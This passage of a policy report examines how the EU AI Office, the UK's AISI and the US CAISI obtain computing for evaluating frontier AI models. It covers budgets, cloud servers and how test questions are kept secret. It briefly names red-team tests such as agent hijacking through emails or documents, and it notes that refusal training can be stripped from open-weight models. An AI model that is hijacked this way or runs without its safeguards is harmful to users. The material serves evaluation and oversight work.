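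The tender came eight months after the report and covers some of the same things, including outside evaluations and cloud support. The Commission fixed the tender's six subjects in advance, so it isn't a discretionary fund. Neither the tender notice nor the July 2026 regulation mentions the recommendation, so these documents don't show whether the Commission rejected it, adopted part of it or never seriously considered it.

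### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a law to increase Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies. The proposal's explanatory text says three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed about the same since.

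The proposal has two main parts that could matter to the AI Office. The first would make it easier to build data centres, aiming to triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years. This might eventually make accelerators cheaper or easier to rent, but it wouldn't reserve any for evaluators. None of the proposal's four stated aims concerns testing AI models.

The second would create common EU levels of "sovereignty" for cloud services, based on auditable criteria. Member states would then have to determine which level each public task needs, to protect confidential data and keep services running if a foreign government or company intervened. Public buyers could also give extra credit to bids that add value in Europe.

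A common scale would help the Office choose a cloud for its most sensitive files. For example, the Office could require the highest level from anyone who stores weapons rubrics, including contractors. But the duty to assess risks would fall on member states, and the Office is part of the Commission, so its use of the scale might be voluntary.

As with a sealed cloud region, the rules could protect a whole test only if the model was open-weight.

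This is a proposal that the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on before it becomes law, so it doesn't change where the Office can run tests today.

### Relying on other people's tests

The AI Office may not plan to run many tests itself. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and the EU's Code of Practice gives outside evaluators a role. If this arrangement works, developers and the evaluators they choose will do most of the testing, and the Office will check whether the results are trustworthy.

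In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, the AI Office reported on a July workshop with experts from 19 organisations. The Office wants to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from developers' management, money and operations. According to an earlier Commission call, the Office already has a Network of Evaluators.

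On 27 November the Office announced an online workshop on embedded evaluation, to be held in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long evaluators should stay, which internal records they should see and when a developer may delay or black out their findings. It also asks whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them.

The call has no question about who should provide the evaluators' computing, but its list of questions is explicitly incomplete and other proposals are welcome. The provision of computing would be a good subject to add. The July regulation already addresses it for the Commission's own tests by letting the Commission set a minimum speed, and the Code or a contract could do the same for embedded evaluators.

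If the Office mostly checks other people's work, it needs fewer machines than AISI. It still needs enough to repeat a suspicious result, test open-weight models whose developers won't cooperate, and find out whether an evaluator's methods work. A few dozen accelerators for part of the year would probably be enough, and the Office could rent them.

### Unpublished arrangements

Article 92, the July regulation and the tender notice don't give the AI Office a share of any supercomputer, but this doesn't establish that the Office has no computing of its own.

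In its 2025 testing exercise, the AI Office ran agent tests before it had a contractor for agent-testing software, so it had a working arrangement that could not have been inferred from Article 92 or the tender. It could also have cloud accounts paid for from the Commission's general IT budget, or an informal agreement with a EuroHPC centre. For security reasons, an evaluator might choose not to disclose where it keeps its tests.

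| Source of computing | What is on record | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' systems | A legal power to demand access and a minimum speed | Who pays, and whether the Commission has used the power |
| Commission's cloud | €180 million in contracts with European suppliers | Whether the Office uses them, and how many accelerators they include |
| Contractors | Cloud support in Lot 6 | Who supplies the machines, and where private tests are kept |
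| EuroHPC | Public bodies could apply in 2024, with a tight limit on inference | The current rules, and any allocation for the Office |

Details about developers' systems are lacking partly because the power is only a few months old. The most useful number to publish would be the size of the Office's EuroHPC allocation, if it has one, because that would show whether the EU expects the Office to test open-weight models in-house or leave that to contractors.

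### The AI Office and AISI compared

| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None over developers; access depends on agreements | Can order access to models on the EU market, with fines for refusal |
| Staff and money | £66 million a year | Reportedly 37 officials in the safety unit, plus a €9.08 million tender |
| Machines | Priority on national supercomputers, and a platform on Amazon's cloud | Lot 6 cloud support and developers' systems; any EuroHPC share is unclear |
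| Tests | Many published tests, some before a model's release | Agent tests in a joint exercise in 2025 |

The whole tender is worth roughly £8 million, about an eighth of what AISI receives in one year. The gap is large even though the figures aren't directly comparable, since the tender excludes the Office's own salaries and AISI's funding covers research as well as testing. If AISI spent half its funding on staff, at £150,000 each including overheads, it would have about 220 people. This is a rough guess, but the real number would have to be much lower to be close to 37.

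Both the EU AI Office and the UK's AISI buy in tests. A contract notice from AISI (2025) describes a £2.3 million contract, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025, to administer a fund for outside evaluations. AISI wanted to increase its number of tests massively. The EU's use of contractors is therefore not a sign of weakness in itself. Unlike the EU AI Office, though, AISI also built a large technical team and its own software, which lets it check and adapt what it buys.

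AISI has the staff, the computers and a record of testing models before their release, but a developer or the US government can take its access away. The Office has a much stronger claim to access, but there is less evidence that it could make full use of it. An order for white-box access to a frontier model would be of little use if nobody in the Office had practised on open-weight models first.

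If the US, in its request of September 2026, had asked companies to withhold Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models from the AI Office as well, the Office couldn't have done much before launch. Once the companies sold those models in Europe, it could have ordered access, probably including access to versions without the usual safeguards, and fined a company that refused. The company might then have had to choose between going against its own government's request and paying a European fine, a conflict the July regulation doesn't cover.

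## How do the United States and other governments provide computing for AI testing?

CAISI, the American testing centre, runs Chinese open-weight models on GPUs in the cloud and tests American closed-weight models through online services. It has far less money than AISI, but its reports are more specific about hardware. They name the type of chip, though not the cloud company.

### A small centre with voluntary agreements

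CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The centre's new name, CAISSI, presumably comes from an order President Trump signed in September 2026. The order requires federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

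Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. A hundred of the 100-billion-token tests described earlier would cost over 60% of CAISI's annual funding.

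In mid-2026 there were two proposals in Congress to increase CAISI's budget. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise it to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. A draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors hadn't formally introduced it. For now CAISI doesn't seem to be growing. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September, describes six teams and says that none is hiring. One team builds infrastructure for large evaluations that have to be finished quickly.

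Companies take part voluntarily. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

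NIST didn't say in its announcement who provides the computing. Google and Microsoft both rent out computing, so they could easily supply machines as well as models. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), Microsoft offers CAISI and AISI "technical expertise and operational experience".

Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website in May without explanation, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cites Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, on AI innovation and security, and a Wall Street Journal report a week later that the White House was reining in the centre.

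Two more reports came out that summer, so the halt to publication was either short or incomplete. One of them, on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, contains the best description of CAISI's computing.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its "own cloud-based servers". The centre didn't use the online service of Z.ai or of any other company that hosts the model. The servers had Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 GPUs.

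CAISI seems to normally test open-weight models by running the weights itself. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based H200s and B200s in April (CAISI, 2026). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says CAISI also ran the weights itself for its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025.

"Own cloud-based servers" most likely means machines that CAISI rents and controls. They could be on an ordinary commercial cloud or in a government-only region.

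Newer chips make it easier to run a large model. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can just about hold the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples at 8 bits per parameter. Eight B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, can hold it and leave 1.3 terabytes for working memory. An evaluator with one such server wouldn't have to split the model between machines, which would be necessary on Isambard-AI.

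CAISI used the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the original 16-bit one, which takes twice the memory. Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. Storing a model's numbers less precisely can make it perform worse, so CAISI checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

That check is worth copying because an evaluator that runs a model itself can configure it poorly. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics questions without a prompt that Z.ai had written for them. A poor configuration could therefore make a dangerous model look weaker than it is.

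### What the test would cost

CAISI doesn't publish what it pays for its servers. At an assumed $6 per GPU-hour, eight GPUs would cost about $34,600 for 30 days, or $8,100 for a week.

CAISI could instead have paid DeepSeek for tokens. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. With the mix of tokens in the earlier example, 100 billion tokens would have cost about $11,800. Renting servers is cheaper if they can finish the work in a week and more expensive if they need a month. Either sum is small even for CAISI, so it can choose between them for reasons other than cost.

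CAISI's tests are also smaller than that example. It limits its agents with "weighted" tokens. Each output token counts in full, each new input token counts for 23%, and every input token, new or repeated, adds another 2%. With the same mix of tokens as before, a million weighted tokens works out at about 26 million ordinary ones:

- output: 1% × 1 = 0.0100
- new input: 4% × 0.23 = 0.0092
- all input: 99% × 0.02 = 0.0198
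- total: 0.039 weighted tokens for each ordinary token

CAISI allows a million weighted tokens for each of its hacking puzzles, so one attempt at all 285 would use at most 7.3 billion unweighted tokens. Its limit per puzzle is about half of AISI's, so its tests could miss some abilities. CAISI says the scores it measures on a public software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and lists token budgets among the likely reasons.

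### Which questions stayed secret?

According to CAISI's report, one reason to avoid online services is that they may produce different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. A hosting company might add its own filters or change the model's settings. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without such changes because that is how people who download the model receive it.

Secrecy would be another good reason, though CAISI doesn't mention it. The evaluation included several private tests:

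- sensitive questions about biology
- 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose
- a test of whether outsiders can hijack an agent through emails, calendar entries or documents
- PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote itself

By running the weights itself, CAISI kept all of these off Z.ai's servers.

CAISI also ran the same safeguard tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison. It reached those models through cloud services, so the biology questions went to servers that run American companies' models. CAISI used other models to grade some of the answers. If it reached the grading models online as well, their providers would have received both the questions and the answers.

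CAISI's arrangement protects test questions from a foreign developer but not from the American ones. CAISI may accept this because the American companies have agreements with it, but a leak from any one of them could still spoil the test for all the others.

The case for secret tests is good, but one popular piece of evidence for it is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with models released about two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it eight months behind. It's tempting to conclude that DeepSeek had prepared for the public tests, but the software scores don't show this clearly:

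| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini dropped slightly more than DeepSeek did. PortBench may simply be harder, which would separate strong models from weaker ones. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its overall comparison more trustworthy than the developer's.

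CAISI could also have tested GLM-5.2 with its training to refuse harmful requests removed. This would have taken some white-box work, for which CAISI already had the weights and the GPUs. It left the training in place, and acknowledges that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove such training. Its safeguard results therefore show the minimum help that a bad actor could get.

### Kimi K3: a test before the weights came out

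CAISI and AISI had less control when they tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, without waiting for the weights. Unless Moonshot shared the weights early, the institutes must have used the model through a service that someone else ran, so the test probably didn't run on Isambard-AI.

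The institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". The report doesn't explain what the problem was. The service may have had too little capacity, though it could handle a fairly large test: ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The institutes may also have been unwilling to send private material to servers they didn't control.

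Kimi K3 finished the network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so in about 20 tasks.

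The Kimi K3 results came a week after the model's release. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, 22 days after that model's release, and includes a share-price figure from 17 July, which suggests it was finished even later. The Kimi K3 report was more limited, however. Its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability was based on ExploitBench alone and was less certain than the estimates for other models.

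AISI planned to repeat the test properly. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the institute as saying it would run Kimi K3 on its set of 70 narrow hacking tests once the weights were public. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

An evaluator can follow the same order with any model that is first offered online and later released as open weights. It can run public tests through the online service in the first week and save the sensitive tests until it can run the model on its own machines.

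### Classified systems and the Energy Department

The May agreements allow testing in classified environments, but NIST's announcement doesn't name a system or an owner.

CAISI may not run those tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns CAISI to lead *unclassified* evaluations and to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Officials from across the government can join its evaluations, and many give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI could plausibly negotiate access to a model while another agency runs the classified part of the tests on its own computers.

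The Energy Department is the obvious partner because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Transformer reports that the department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI there.

According to its reports, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud GPUs, not on an Energy Department machine. A single eight-GPU server is enough for models of about that size, so CAISI has little need for a supercomputer for this work. The department's laboratories could offer secure buildings and staff with clearances, which are scarcer than computing power.

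Agencies have at least shared their knowledge. For its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI used private benchmarks it had built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

### Bringing the model to the government

Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, is trying the reverse arrangement, in which developers bring their models to the test questions. It has launched a programme called the AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026). NIST provides a closed-off testbed with common data and scoring, and developers volunteer models for tests on data that the models haven't seen.

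This protects the questions better than sending them to a developer's service. But it presumably requires a developer to hand over a working model, which makers of closed-weight frontier models rarely do. The programme is in its first phase and measures performance on a broad range of tasks, so it doesn't replace CAISI's work on weapons and hacking.

CAISI is also looking into a system similar to the protected joint machine described earlier. According to NIST's *Announcement*, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for secure computing between organisations.

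### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Example | Who could see the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights on cloud servers the evaluator controls | CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Possibly the cloud company, but not the developer |
| A closed-weight model through an online service | CAISI's and AISI's tests of American models | The developer or the cloud company that serves the model |
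| A future open-weight model through a service | The joint test of Kimi K3 | Whoever hosted the model |
| A public supercomputer | AISI's research on Isambard-AI | The university's administrators |
| A government testbed that developers come to | NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | NIST |
| A classified system | Allowed by CAISI's agreements | Cleared officials, and perhaps the developer's cleared staff |

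Canada, Japan, Singapore and several other countries also have testing institutes, and some of them have large public supercomputers, but that doesn't show that the institutes use them. The best evidence is a test report like CAISI's that lists where the weights came from, what chips ran them and which services the evaluator used. Evaluators can disclose this in a few sentences without revealing anything about the test questions.

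### Do governments lend each other computers?

The international network of evaluators is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST, it has published a list of key practices and open questions. Common practices make it easier to compare results across countries, but each institute still needs computing to run its tests.

Its members share software. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the standard agent from AISI's Inspect and rebuilt ExploitBench to run in Inspect. Members also share tests and results, as they did for Kimi K3, and have divided up work, as in the 2025 joint exercise with the EU's AI Office.

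None of this required one government to lend machines to another. In the closest case, two governments tested Kimi K3 together, but the report doesn't say whose computers they used for the sandboxes. Each institute could have run its own part and sent the other the scores.

Lending computing time would be fairly simple technically. The UK could host an open-weight model for a small foreign institute on sixteen accelerators, about 0.3% of Isambard-AI, without much effect on other users. The institute could keep its sandbox and answer keys on its own computers and send only the prompts.

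But those prompts would then be on another state's computer. An institute that avoids American clouds because of American law might also object to putting its weapons questions on a computer in Bristol. Allies also compete over access to models, as the American request to keep new ones from AISI showed. An institute that needs eight or sixteen accelerators for a month would probably spend less renting them at home than negotiating the agreement.
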